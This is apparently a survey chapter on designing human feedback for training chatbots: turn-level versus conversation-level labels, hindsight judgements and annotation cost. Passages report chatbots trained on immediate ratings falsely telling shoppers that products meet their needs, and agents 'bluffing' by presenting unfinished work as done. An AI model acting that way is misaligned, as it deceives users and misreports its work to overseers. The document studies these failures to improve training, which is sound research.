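Comparing every reply separated the fine-tuned model from the untuned one best, with the fine-tuned model winning 93% of conversations, against 70% when whole conversations were compared. Part of this lead comes from how the researchers counted. They left out the opening reply and gave each conversation to the model that won more of the remaining five turns. The fine-tuned model won 82% of those turns. If each turn were an independent 82% chance, it would win the majority of five turns 96% of the time, so pooling the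 turns is enough to explain the jump to 93%. Across all six turns it won 80%, which is a fairer figure for a single label and still clearly better than 70%.

The two methods also differ in whether the judge takes part in the conversation. A participant notices at once when a reply makes no sense, while someone reading another person's chat may skim past it. Workers who rated one bot at the end of their own chat separated these two models by 73% on which seemed more human, compared with 54% for workers who read other people's conversations. So some of the advantage of judging every reply may come from taking part in the conversation.

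Whole-conversation methods did better on the other two comparisons, but the evidence is weaker. For the smaller model, the gap between 49% and 56% could easily be chance, because comparisons of every reply typically covered fewer than 40 conversations. For reply length, the ranking of methods depends on the assumption that the main BlenderBot is better. Smith and colleagues expected it to be, so they counted a higher win rate as greater sensitivity. They suspect that seeing two conversations side by side makes a difference in length more obvious. If workers just like longer replies, making that difference more obvious adds bias rather than accuracy.

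Comparing every reply also makes a bot that repeats or contradicts itself look better than it would in a conversation of its own. Both bots answer the same conversation, which consists of whichever replies the worker liked best, so neither has to continue from its own earlier mistakes.

A single rating at the end has different problems. Smith and colleagues used regression to see how well workers' marks for each turn predicted their final ratings, and later turns generally counted for more. They read this as a possible recency bias, which psychologists have often found when people judge something immediately. But the first turns were mostly greetings, so later turns may have revealed more about the bot. The final ratings were also the least repeatable of the measures, and they varied with the day workers gave them.

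Smith and colleagues say that researchers would need to test many more pairs of models before drawing general rules. Judging every reply worked best when chatbots gave nonsensical replies, which today's chatbots rarely do. Subtle differences over several turns now matter more.

### Training on one label per conversation

The simplest way to train on whole conversations is to give each one a single reward. Developers can fit a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons of finished conversations, then run reinforcement learning as usual. Shani and colleagues call this multi-turn RLHF. They also propose multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), which doesn't assume that every conversation has a score.

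MTPO trains a separate model to predict P, the chance that a judge prefers one finished conversation to another that began with the same prompt. It then looks for the chatbot π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, and no other chatbot beats π* more than half the time. Suppose people prefer brisk conversations to warm ones, warm ones to thorough ones, and thorough ones to brisk ones, each time by 60 to 40. No set of scores can represent this. At the equilibrium, the chatbot uses each style a third of the time, which wins exactly half its comparisons against any of the three. (The actual method adds the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.)

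The label comes only at the end, so the method needs a way to judge replies along the way. It uses a value function, which estimates how well a conversation will turn out from its current point:

$$V(x_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(x_{\text{end}} \succ \pi') - \text{drift penalties still to come} \mid x_h\big]$$

Here x_h is the conversation up to turn h, and x_end is the finished conversation. Suppose the chatbot gives the tenant Response A two thirds of the time and asks C's question one third of the time. Conversations that start with A beat a typical conversation 45% of the time, and those that start with C beat it 60% of the time. Ignoring the drift penalty, the value at the start is 2/3 × 0.45 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.50. C is therefore 0.10 better than expected and A is 0.05 worse, even though the only label came at the end.

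Each update multiplies a reply's probability by e^(ηQ), where Q is the expected result after that reply and η is the learning rate. If η is 2, the odds of asking rather than answering rise by a factor of e^(2 × 0.15), or 1.35, so the chatbot asks 40% of the time instead of 33%. Shani and colleagues prove that repeating such updates, with the drift penalty included, leads to the equilibrium. The proof applies when the method computes every value exactly, but in practice a neural network estimates them.

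#### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, one small language model played a teacher and another played a student who preferred a particular way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities. The teacher had to find this out during the conversation. Google's Gemini Ultra provided the preferences for training and also judged the results in this table:

| Comparison | Models with 770 million parameters | Models with 3 billion parameters |
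|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | at least 93% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The multi-turn methods clearly won, but not necessarily because the judge had seen how the conversations ended. The researchers trained two kinds of single-turn model. For the first, the judge compared two replies and had to guess their effect on the rest of the conversation. For the second, the researchers continued the conversation from both replies, and the judge compared the results. The model trained on guesses won 51.5% of their direct comparisons, which were judged by a smaller model, Flan-T5 XL. The other model should have done much better if the main problem were the difficulty of predicting a reply's effect.

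Multi-turn RLHF beat both of them about 60% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest two reasons that fit this pattern. A label based on how the old chatbot continued goes out of date as training changes the chatbot. Single-turn comparisons also cover only replies to the same conversation so far, so they don't test whether a quite different conversation would have been better. This weakens the case for just showing annotators a few more turns, though a language model asked to think about the whole conversation may forecast better than a hurried person.

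No people judged any of these conversations. The researchers say they aimed to match Gemini's preferences, so the results show that the training works but not that users would like the teacher more. A second experiment used a more objective measure, the price at which a simulated dealer sold a car. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average score of 58.4. MTPO reached 58.6 with a preference model trained only on which of two conversations was better, while multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2. One comparison per pair of conversations can evidently provide enough information when there are many comparisons and the judge is consistent.

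### Which reply deserves the credit

Comparisons cost more to get from people than from a program, and a label that covers many turns gives little information about each one. If ten replies contribute equally and independently to a conversation's quality, each accounts for a tenth of the variation. Learning the effect of one reply then takes roughly ten times as many whole-conversation labels as equally careful judgements of that reply alone.

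Labels on whole conversations are noisier because they also depend on what the user says. When annotators compare two candidates for the last reply, everything before it is identical, so any difference comes from the reply. Two complete conversations diverge after the first turn, and one may go better just because the user happened to mention a useful detail. Labels on single replies are more likely to be biased against replies that help later in the conversation, and collecting more data reduces noise but not this bias.

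Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, try to recover a reward for each turn from the final outcome. Their implicit process reward model learns only from outcomes, but its score for a whole text can be split among the parts, much as a DPO score is a sum over tokens. They found rewards for whole turns more stable than rewards for single tokens. In maths tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation, adding the turn rewards to three standard reinforcement learning algorithms gave better results than earlier methods. However, splitting a score adds no information, so if the chatbot always asks about the country and the inventory together, no number of outcomes will show which question helped.

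### Reward models trained on the last reply

Most existing preference data can't train a reward model to score whole conversations. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that pairs in standard datasets are mostly single exchanges or longer conversations that differ only in the last reply.

When labels only compare replies to the same prompt, adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for that prompt doesn't change how well it fits them. Here the prompt is the whole conversation before the last reply. A reward model can therefore fit every label perfectly and still give a high score to a conversation in which the chatbot contradicted itself for nine turns, as long as the tenth reply is good.

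To fill this gap, Li and colleagues generated pairs of conversations that differ over up to five turns. They took the opening of an existing conversation and had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice, playing both user and assistant. In the worse version, the assistant secretly rewrote each request into a similar one and answered that instead, so its replies were fluent but didn't quite address what the user had asked. They added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on the combined set.

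They tested it by having a chatbot write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns and continue with the one the reward model scored highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the resulting conversations better than those guided by a reward model trained only on the ordinary pairs, and the margin usually grew with the number of candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, with most of the gain in reasoning.

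These results are encouraging, but neither test required the model to compare whole conversations. The candidates at each turn followed the same conversation so far, so any improvement in scoring the earlier turns would cancel out. The gain must come from judging the new reply better, perhaps including how well it fits the earlier turns. The worse conversations all had the same kind of fault, so the model may mainly have learned to detect answers that don't address the question. A better test would give the model two finished conversations and check whether it picks the one people prefer. Li and colleagues suggest testing on human judgements, and note that their conversations were short.

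### Judgements in users' own replies

Users constantly judge replies without being asked. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used a model to label these per-turn judgements in engineers' messages to a coding assistant. The dataset covers 125,528 sessions and 535,737 rounds, each made up of a user's message and the assistant's full response. Much of the evidence is indirect. An engineer who moves on to a new requirement has probably accepted the last piece of work, while one who rephrases the same request probably hasn't. The model also labelled whether a complaint was fair, and used "neutral" for unclear cases.

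Engineers can run the code before they reply, so their judgements can reflect more than an annotator would see on the page. The Qwen Team's loss, which needs only one response to each request, compares every approved or rejected stretch of work, S, with a running average:

$$\ell(S) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w\,\sigma\big(\beta(r(S)-z)\big) & \text{if the user approved} \\ -\lambda_l\,\sigma\big(\beta(z-r(S))\big) & \text{if the user objected} \end{cases}$$

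Here r(S) is the sum of the log probability ratios between the trained model and the starting model, z is the running average of r, and the two λs set how much approvals and objections count. On an internal benchmark of software problems, the model trained this way solved 28.1%, compared with 14.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. On problems from a public benchmark that it failed to solve, an AI judge scored it 34.5% higher for efficiency and 26.5% higher for communication.

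More than three quarters of the labels were neutral, however, and it's risky to read anything into silence. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this precise with the example of a user who copies a reply. A copy requires that the user likes the reply and also acts on it:

$$P(\text{copy}) = P(\text{likes it}) \times P(\text{copies} \mid \text{likes it})$$

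Suppose 80% of users like an explanation of deposit law, and 25% of those users copy it. Suppose also that 50% like a template letter, and 80% of those users copy it. The copy rates are then 20% and 40%, so a reward model that treats every missing copy as dislike will rank the letter higher. Dividing each rate by the share of satisfied users who copy gives the correct 80% and 50%. But the developer has to estimate that share, because the logs don't show which of the users who didn't copy were satisfied.

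### Comparing long agent runs

Many AI systems now work as agents that take dozens of steps before delivering a result, and several projects in 2026 asked people to compare complete runs. In *CoArena* (2026), a user submits a task for a desktop computer, two agents carry it out, and the user chooses between the runs without knowing which agent produced each one. In *DSArena* (2026), users compare two full analyses of their own data and can tick reasons for their vote. *LH-Bench* (2026) shows annotators two app interfaces that agents built from the same design, with a link to that design.

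The projects differ in how closely people examine the results. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) has 6,858 comparisons of websites built by agents and includes only votes from people who spent between one and ten minutes using the sites. For *GAMEGO* (2026), six experts played both games to the end before choosing.

In one part of that study, which compared three ways of describing the task, the experts' choices agreed 81.7% of the time. This isn't strong evidence that they agreed more than people do in datasets of single replies, where agreement is moderate, because the contests were lopsided. The winners took 69.0%, 85.7% and 86.6% of decisive votes. Ignoring ties, experts who favoured the winning side at those rates without looking at the particular games would agree about 70% of the time. The corresponding kappa is roughly 0.4, so playing the games through didn't make the experts unusually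 consistent.

Votes on complete runs can still reveal things that fixed tests miss. *Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer, and some rankings were the reverse of those on standard benchmarks. The reversal doesn't show which ranking is right, since users may value something the benchmarks don't measure or overlook an error that a benchmark would detect. People who judge a finished website or game also see little of how the agent made it, so they could vote for an agent that deleted someone's files along the way.

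Arena (2026), which runs Chatbot Arena, gave up pairwise votes for its first leaderboard of agents. It assigns a model to each session at random and compares each model's outcomes with the average across models. Random assignment gives the models similar users and tasks, so nobody has to sit through two runs. By 13 August 2026, Arena had covered 1,793,983 sessions and 49 models.

The leaderboard averaged five signals, though Arena has since updated them. Three came from users: whether they finally clicked "approve" or "disapprove" on a task, whether their messages contained more praise than complaints, and whether they accepted the agent's fix after correcting it. The other two came from the agent's tools and measured how quickly it recovered from failed commands and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist.

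Random assignment doesn't protect these signals from an agent that makes its work look better than it is. Arena found that agents occasionally presented incomplete work as finished, which it calls "bluffing", and a user who doesn't notice this will click "approve".

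## Judging after the consequences are known

An annotator gives a hindsight judgement after seeing the real or simulated consequences of following a chatbot's advice. A whole-conversation judgement usually comes too early to reflect these consequences, because people rate the conversation before they have tried the advice. The tenant might approve Response B three weeks before the landlord demands the unpaid rent. Labels based on the next few turns of a conversation would also come before that demand.

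### Why a judgement on the spot can reward false hope

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make the case for hindsight in five steps:

1. The value of advice lies in what happens after the user acts on it.
2. An annotator who judges straight away has to predict this.
3. The response can influence the prediction, since it may be the annotator's main source of information.
4. Training therefore rewards responses that raise expectations, even if the results are poor.
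5. If the annotator instead sees an outcome that doesn't depend on the response's claims, raising expectations no longer earns a reward.

In one example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. None of the shop's three sets is 8K, but only the chatbot can see the specifications. A chatbot trained on immediate judgements told the shopper that Options A and C were 8K. One trained on hindsight judgements said that none of the sets was.

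The researchers score the result with a fixed rule called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a set that fails the requirement scores −1. For a suitable set, the score is the lowest price among suitable sets divided by the price paid. If two suitable sets cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the more expensive one scores 0.77.

A shopper who believes the false claim and buys A or C therefore scores −1. One who hears the truth and buys nothing scores 0, the best result available. But suppose the first shopper leaves the conversation 95% sure that the set is 8K, and thinks it's the cheapest 8K set. They expect the purchase to score 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, so they will probably rate the chatbot higher than the shopper who bought nothing.

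In simplified notation, the two judgements are

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(s\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W(s)}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here s is the state of the world, such as whether the set is 8K, z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and U is the resulting utility. In both formulas, z affects what the user decides to do. In the first, z also determines b, the user's beliefs about the world, so a chatbot can raise the value by changing those beliefs. In the second, the state of the world comes from a separate simulator, P_W, which isn't given the conversation.

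Waiting for people to suffer the effects of bad advice before labelling it would be slow and often unethical, so Liang and colleagues use a simulator. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a language model simulates the consequences, and the annotator sees these before choosing between two conversations. The result is an ordinary preference pair, so developers can train on it with the usual losses.

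### What happened in training

The researchers built three settings, in which a chatbot advised on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Every conversation offered three options, each with a price and eight features. They trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,000 pairs per setting. Llama-3.1-70B acted as the customer, the simulator and the judge, and no people labelled the pairs.

With immediate judgements, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell, but with hindsight judgements both rose. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

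| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate judgements | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight judgements | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate judgements | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight judgements | 0.41 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. They would have done better to buy nothing. Their instructions reserved the lowest ratings for misleading information, but they rated the chatbot nearly perfect because they couldn't tell that what it said was false. PPO did more harm than DPO, which fits the fourth step of the argument, because PPO keeps generating new responses and pushing them towards whatever the reward model scores highest, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs.

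The hindsight judgements in the table were partial, because the customer learned about the item they had bought but not about the others. A chatbot can still deceive customers about the items they didn't buy. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it, got adjustable racks and had no reason to complain, though the purchase scores only 0.81. To catch this, an annotator would also have to see the alternatives.

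### The test with people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. One version was trained with DPO on immediate judgements and the other on hindsight judgements. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

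| Measure | Immediate judgements | Hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

As the first row shows, people rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, so ordinary ratings would have given a developer no reason to prefer the more honest one. For the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, the researchers found no significant correlation between people's first ratings and their true utility.

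Chance variation among participants is very unlikely to explain the difference in utility (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸). But the study used only ten shopping scenarios, with pre-written replies, and nobody spent their own money. It also tested chatbots trained on a language model's judgements, so it doesn't show how well people's own hindsight judgements work as training data. In a separate check, the majority of 30 people preferred the same conversation as Llama-3.1-70B in all ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but with so few scenarios it's compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%.

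The researchers also gave the shopping models general tests of honesty. The figures are for Llama-3-8B, and higher is better.

| Test | Before training | Immediate judgements | Hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM, avoiding false statements | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, refusing to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| HaluEval, spotting false answers | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
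| HaluEval, spotting false summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| HaluEval, spotting false replies in a dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Learning to mislead shoppers seems to have made the model slightly worse at unrelated tasks, while learning to be honest with them made it better. On HaluEval's answers and summaries, most of the gap between the two methods comes from immediate judgements lowering the model's scores, and hindsight judgements gain only one or two points over the original model. On dialogue, most of the gap comes from hindsight judgements, which gain four points, while immediate judgements lose one.

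*Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 follow-up, reports further evidence that RLHF makes models indifferent to the truth. But it tested the RLHF-trained models from *RLHS*, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Hindsight or fact-checking?

During the conversation, the chatbot's product table already showed whether a television was 8K, so an annotator with the same table could have caught the false claim without any simulation. The experiments compare judgements made in hindsight with those of someone who can't see the table, so part of the benefit may come simply from giving the judge the facts.

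When fact-checking is possible, it takes less effort than finding out the consequences. An annotator who looks up the law can reject Response B without knowing how the landlord reacted. Hindsight helps when no source has the answer beforehand, for example when the question is whether a polite letter works better on landlords than a threat of court. The shopping experiments provide little evidence about such cases, which are also the hardest to simulate.

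### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator can still remove the incentive to deceive, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user. They tested this by using Llama-2-7B, the model they were training, as its own simulator. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 but stayed far above the −0.71 from immediate judgements.

This works if the errors are random. Suppose asking for the deposit in writing succeeds 70% of the time and skipping the rent succeeds 30% of the time. If the simulator reports the wrong outcome in a fifth of cases, the reported success rates become 62% and 38%. The labels are noisier, but the better advice still wins more often.

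Systematic errors are worse. If simulated landlords never pursue unpaid rent, skipping the rent might succeed 90% of the time in simulation. The chatbot then learns to recommend skipping it, without having deceived the simulator. This is especially likely when the chatbot acts as its own simulator, because the same mistaken belief about the law can lead it both to give bad advice and to predict that the advice will work. So the fifth step of the argument holds for false claims about the outcome, but training can still favour advice that works only in simulation.

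Running simulations with several different models should help with errors that the models don't share. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a related check, in which simulators built on different models re-create a real conversation and a judge lists where the simulated user behaves differently from the real one. Developers could check the decisions in hindsight simulations this way, but they would still need real outcomes to check the consequences.

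### When the outcome depends on luck

Whether advice works depends partly on luck, but ordinary luck averages out with enough data. For example, if one piece of advice succeeds 70% of the time and another 40%, the better one wins 78% of the comparisons in which only one succeeds.

Rare disasters don't average out in this way, because a comparison records which outcome was better but not by how much. Suppose Response A always leaves the tenant £800 better off. Response B leaves them £1,000 better off 19 times out of 20, but the twentieth time the landlord sues and they end up £5,000 worse off. B is worth £700 on average, so A is the better advice. But an annotator who sees one outcome of each will prefer B 95% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model will score B higher by ln 19, or 2.94. More data would make the model more certain of this wrong ranking. Strength labels wouldn't be enough to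 correct it either, since one "much better" label with a weight of 3 can't outweigh 19 "slightly better" labels with a weight of 1 each.

An annotator who knows that tenants can be sued might get this right when judging on the spot. Judging in hindsight can therefore be worse than judging on the spot when the main danger is unlikely. In simulation, unlike in real life, a developer can avoid this problem by running the same advice many times and either showing the annotator the whole range of outcomes or averaging the utilities directly.

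### When the outcome takes years

Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight judgements approach the ideal ones as the annotator sees further ahead. If people value each later period γ times as much as the one before, and rewards in one period range from r_min to r_max, then stopping after N periods changes the difference between two outcomes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

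The error shrinks exponentially, but can still do so slowly. If people discount the future by 1% a month, γ is 0.99. In the worst case, 88% of the largest possible difference could still lie ahead after a year, and 30% after ten years. A dispute over a deposit is usually finished within months, but the bound offers little reassurance for advice about a career or a marriage.

Real long-term outcomes are also hard to trace to a particular response. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out that many other things happen in users' lives, and that diary studies and surveys that follow people over time are hard to run at scale. Results usually arrive too late to affect the model's training. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to improve well-being, likewise says that longer-term outcomes are hard to turn into frequent training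 signals.

Developers may be tempted to measure something easier than users' judgements of their own outcomes. Denton and colleagues describe how recommender systems moved from counting clicks to optimising for long-term value, but mostly defined that value as whether users kept coming back, which can reward addiction. They also raise the problem of paternalism, since people disagree about what a good life is. Asking users to judge their own outcomes avoids some of this, but the developer still decides when to ask, and the timing can change the answer. For example, a tenant who skipped the rent might be glad after a month but regret it a year later, when a new landlord wants a reference.

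### Asking real users later

For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again when a related email appears. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They lowered their trust rating for 32 conversations and raised it for 8. One participant had relied on the chatbot when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

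This shows that delayed ratings can contain new information, but not how often hindsight reverses a judgement. The change in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the other four measures didn't change significantly. Some of the decline may come from the study itself, since one participant said the repeated surveys had made them more wary of the chatbot's flattery. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that anyone had acted on the advice, and 69% of the conversations were about homework. The researchers didn't use the ratings to train a model.

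A much larger trial suggests that later well-being is not a sensitive enough measure for labelling single responses. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal problem or, in the control group, about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. If the average effect of a whole conversation is too small to detect, we can learn almost nothing about one reply from one user's well-being weeks later.

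Averages over large groups may still be useful for comparing versions of a chatbot. In the same trial, people whose chatbot had access to their personal details later reported higher well-being than those whose chatbot didn't. About 95% of participants returned for the second session, so follow-up on this scale is possible, at least with paid volunteers.

Users can also correct a judgement only if they find out what went wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average, which fits the claim that immediate approval can reward harmful responses. But the effect on training may be weaker. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best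 of up to 32 responses, the share of responses that carried this risk hardly changed.

Approval was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's suggestions in ways that didn't reflect their values, often because they regretted it and said so in the same conversation. Some had sent messages the chatbot wrote for them and later complained that "it wasn't me". But when users had come to believe something false, approval stayed above average, and most expressed no regret. A tenant who skips the rent on the chatbot's advice and gets sued will know that the advice was bad, but one who is wrongly told that the landlord may keep the deposit, and never asks for it back, could still give the chatbot a thumbs up a year later.

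## What richer labels cost annotators

An annotator who has picked A for the tenant could also highlight the advice about the rent, tick "weak advice", say how much better A is, and write a sentence explaining why. Each extra answer takes time and mental effort. If annotators agree less on the extra answers than on the choice, developers need more annotators per item. The extra questions can also affect the main judgement or the data recorded with it.

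### When an extra label pays for itself

Suppose a plain choice takes c seconds and the extra label adds e seconds. A fixed budget of annotator time then buys fewer of the richer labels, so each one has to be worth more than

$$1 + \frac{e}{c}$$

plain choices. A label that takes 9% longer must be worth more than 1.09 plain labels, and one that doubles the time must be worth more than two. "Worth" here means the number of plain choices that would train the model equally well.

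Two earlier results show how the rule works. In the Orca experiment by Just and colleagues, about 3,000 pairs with explanations were as effective as 9,000 without, so each explained pair was worth about three plain ones. If a person takes a minute and a half to write an explanation, adding it saves time overall when the plain choice takes more than 45 seconds. Language models wrote the explanations in that experiment, so people's might be worth more or less. Kaufmann and colleagues ranked pairs by how far annotators agreed and matched the standard method with about 30% fewer pairs, which makes each pair worth 1.4 plain ones. But measuring agreement took four annotators per pair, so the method is worthwhile for a developer who already has four votes per pair but not for one who would have to buy the other three.

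The rule leaves out fixed costs, such as writing guidelines and training annotators, which weigh most on small projects.

### Why marking long responses can be cheap

The most encouraging figures come from CH-Wang and colleagues, whose annotators took 455 seconds per pair to mark spans, tick reasons and choose the better response, compared with 419 seconds to make the choice alone. The researchers excluded unusually long or short times to reduce the effect of breaks. They attribute the small difference to the difficulty of the choice, which already required annotators to read a hard question and two long responses and think about what was good or bad in each. They cite a 2007 study of annotator rationales by Zaidan and colleagues as also finding that making such reasons explicit adds little burden.

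Even so, 36 extra seconds seems too little time for the added work. Annotators averaged about 10 marks and 40 ticked boxes per pair, which would leave 0.7 seconds for each action. Either marking replaced some of the time annotators otherwise spent weighing the two responses, or the timings differed for some other reason. The outlier rule may also have removed some of the pairs with the most faults to mark.

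CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their method is more than nine times faster per training pair, because one session gives about 10.4 pairs instead of one. They rightly warn against simply counting pairs, since several are edits of the same response. They also report that the extra 9% of annotation time raises Elo from 1612 to 1634. This understates the method's benefit, because the model rated 1612 also learned from rewrites based on the marks. The model trained on plain choices, rated 1465, is a fairer baseline, although the marks may not account for the whole gap.

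If reading takes up most of an annotator's time, c is large and e/c is small. But the tenant's two responses total only 52 words. If an annotator can read them and choose in 30 seconds, the same 36 seconds of marking gives a break-even point of 2.2 instead of 1.09.

### Short texts and written comments

*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) timed crowdworkers on single sentences from film reviews. Some labelled a sentence as positive or negative, some saw the correct label and highlighted the words that supported it, and some did both.

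| Task | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|
| Label | 141 |
| Highlight, with the label given | 110 |
| Label and highlight | 263 |

Doing both took 87% longer than labelling alone, and slightly longer than the two separate tasks added together, so reading the sentence only once saved no time. Deciding whether one sentence is positive shouldn't take over two minutes, so these times probably include instructions and pauses. The 178 workers did only about ten annotations each. If every figure includes the same overhead, an experienced annotator's ratio of combined time to labelling time would be higher than 1.87.

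The researchers then compared models trained on the data annotators could produce in a given time, with and without highlights. In 48 hours, annotators could label 1,229 sentences, or label and highlight 657. Training with highlights also pushed the model to rely on the words people had marked. One test counted a film review as correct only if the model was right about both the original and a version edited to have the opposite meaning. The model started at 71.8% and reached 77.1% with labels alone and 78.7% with highlights. That difference is within the variation between training runs, so adding highlights helped about as much as spending the same time on more labels.

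Joshi and colleagues also found that 30 minutes of highlighting sentences that already had labels helped about as much as 24 hours of new labels. This comparison makes highlighting look more useful than it is. Thirty minutes is only enough time to highlight 16 sentences, and 24 hours of new labels brought no improvement on the test with edited reviews.

Wu and colleagues found that marking faults and giving preferences both took about 6 minutes per question. In that time, workers giving preferences compared four responses with each other, which makes six pairs, at about one minute per pair. Workers marking faults covered only one response, but they also pointed out what it had missed in the source passages and rewrote it. At $1.65 per question, or $16.50 an hour, each pairwise preference cost about 28 cents.

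So equal times don't mean that marking adds no work, but they do make the study's comparison of the two training methods fairer. If both sets of labels covered the same questions, as the description suggests, the method based on marks achieved its lead on completeness with no more annotator time than ordinary RLHF. Marking and correcting an answer is also much quicker than writing one, which took the people who built the underlying dataset about 15 minutes per question.

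Writing a comment takes longer than clicking a choice. For *MINT*, a test of how well models use feedback while solving problems, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimated that a person needs 96 seconds to comment on one turn and that 100 comments cost $90, which implies a wage of about $34 an hour. At the rate Wu and colleagues paid, the same comments would cost $44. These are 2023 prices for general workers. For the tenant's question, a developer might need a housing lawyer, whose time costs far more. The break-even ratio stays the same if the lawyer provides both the choice and the extra label.

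### What a whole conversation costs

Longer interactions take longer to judge, but not always in proportion. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that people comparing very short video clips spent much of their time working out what was happening. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest clips for which this was true, so that people didn't spend so much of their time working out what was happening in each new clip.

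Smith and colleagues recorded how long crowdworkers spent comparing chatbots. For each pair of bots and each question, such as which bot people would prefer to talk to, comparing every reply took 5.73 hours and comparing whole conversations took 6.03 hours. Dividing by the average number of judgements gives 89 seconds per reply and 67 seconds per pair of conversations. Workers also had to write a reason for each judgement, and those judging every reply wrote about nine words on average.

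The paper doesn't specify whether the 6.03 hours include holding the conversations. They probably don't, because 67 seconds is barely enough to read two conversations of twelve messages each and give a reason. For comparison, chatting with a bot and rating it in the one-bot method took about 4 minutes per conversation. Developers can spread the time spent chatting over more comparisons by reusing conversations, since five with each bot give 25 pairs to compare.

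The time workers spend on each judgement matters less than the total time needed to get a reliable answer. The next table gives rough estimates of how much worker time it would take for the study's win rates to reach statistical significance at the 5% level. The estimates treat judgements as independent and exclude workers' training time.

| Main BlenderBot against | Every reply | Whole conversations, already held | Whole conversations, held for the purpose |
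|---|---|---|---|
| No dialogue fine-tuning | 17 minutes | 27 minutes | 66 minutes |
| No minimum reply length | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 46 minutes |

A different method is faster in each comparison, consistent with the win rates. Smith and colleagues' estimates, which include training, show roughly the same pattern. They caution that a handful of reused conversations may not represent how the bot usually behaves. The second row, for example, relies on only four conversations with each bot.

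A single rating at the end of a chat is easy to collect but noisy. When the researchers split the data into blocks of 45 minutes of work, the win rates calculated from these ratings had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 percentage points across blocks. The standard deviation was only 6 to 9 points when annotators instead compared whole conversations that bots had held with themselves. Because noise shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, the ratings would need about three and a half times as much work to reach the same precision. However, each rated chat answered three questions about the bot, while each comparison answered only one.

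### Mental effort

Quick labels can still be tiring, but there is much less direct evidence on effort than on time. Henley and Piorkowski (2024) provide the closest evidence in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*. They watched people label chatbot conversations in spreadsheets. These people switched back and forth to a separate document of rules, entered labels that weren't allowed, and scrolled up to check how they had handled earlier cases.

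The researchers built a tool that shows the rules beside the conversation, blocks invalid labels and brings up past decisions. It can also show the annotator a series of yes-or-no questions and set the label from the answers. Ten employees of a large technology company tried both the tool and a spreadsheet. They reported lower mental load with the tool, found it easier and preferred it, but the work took no less time.

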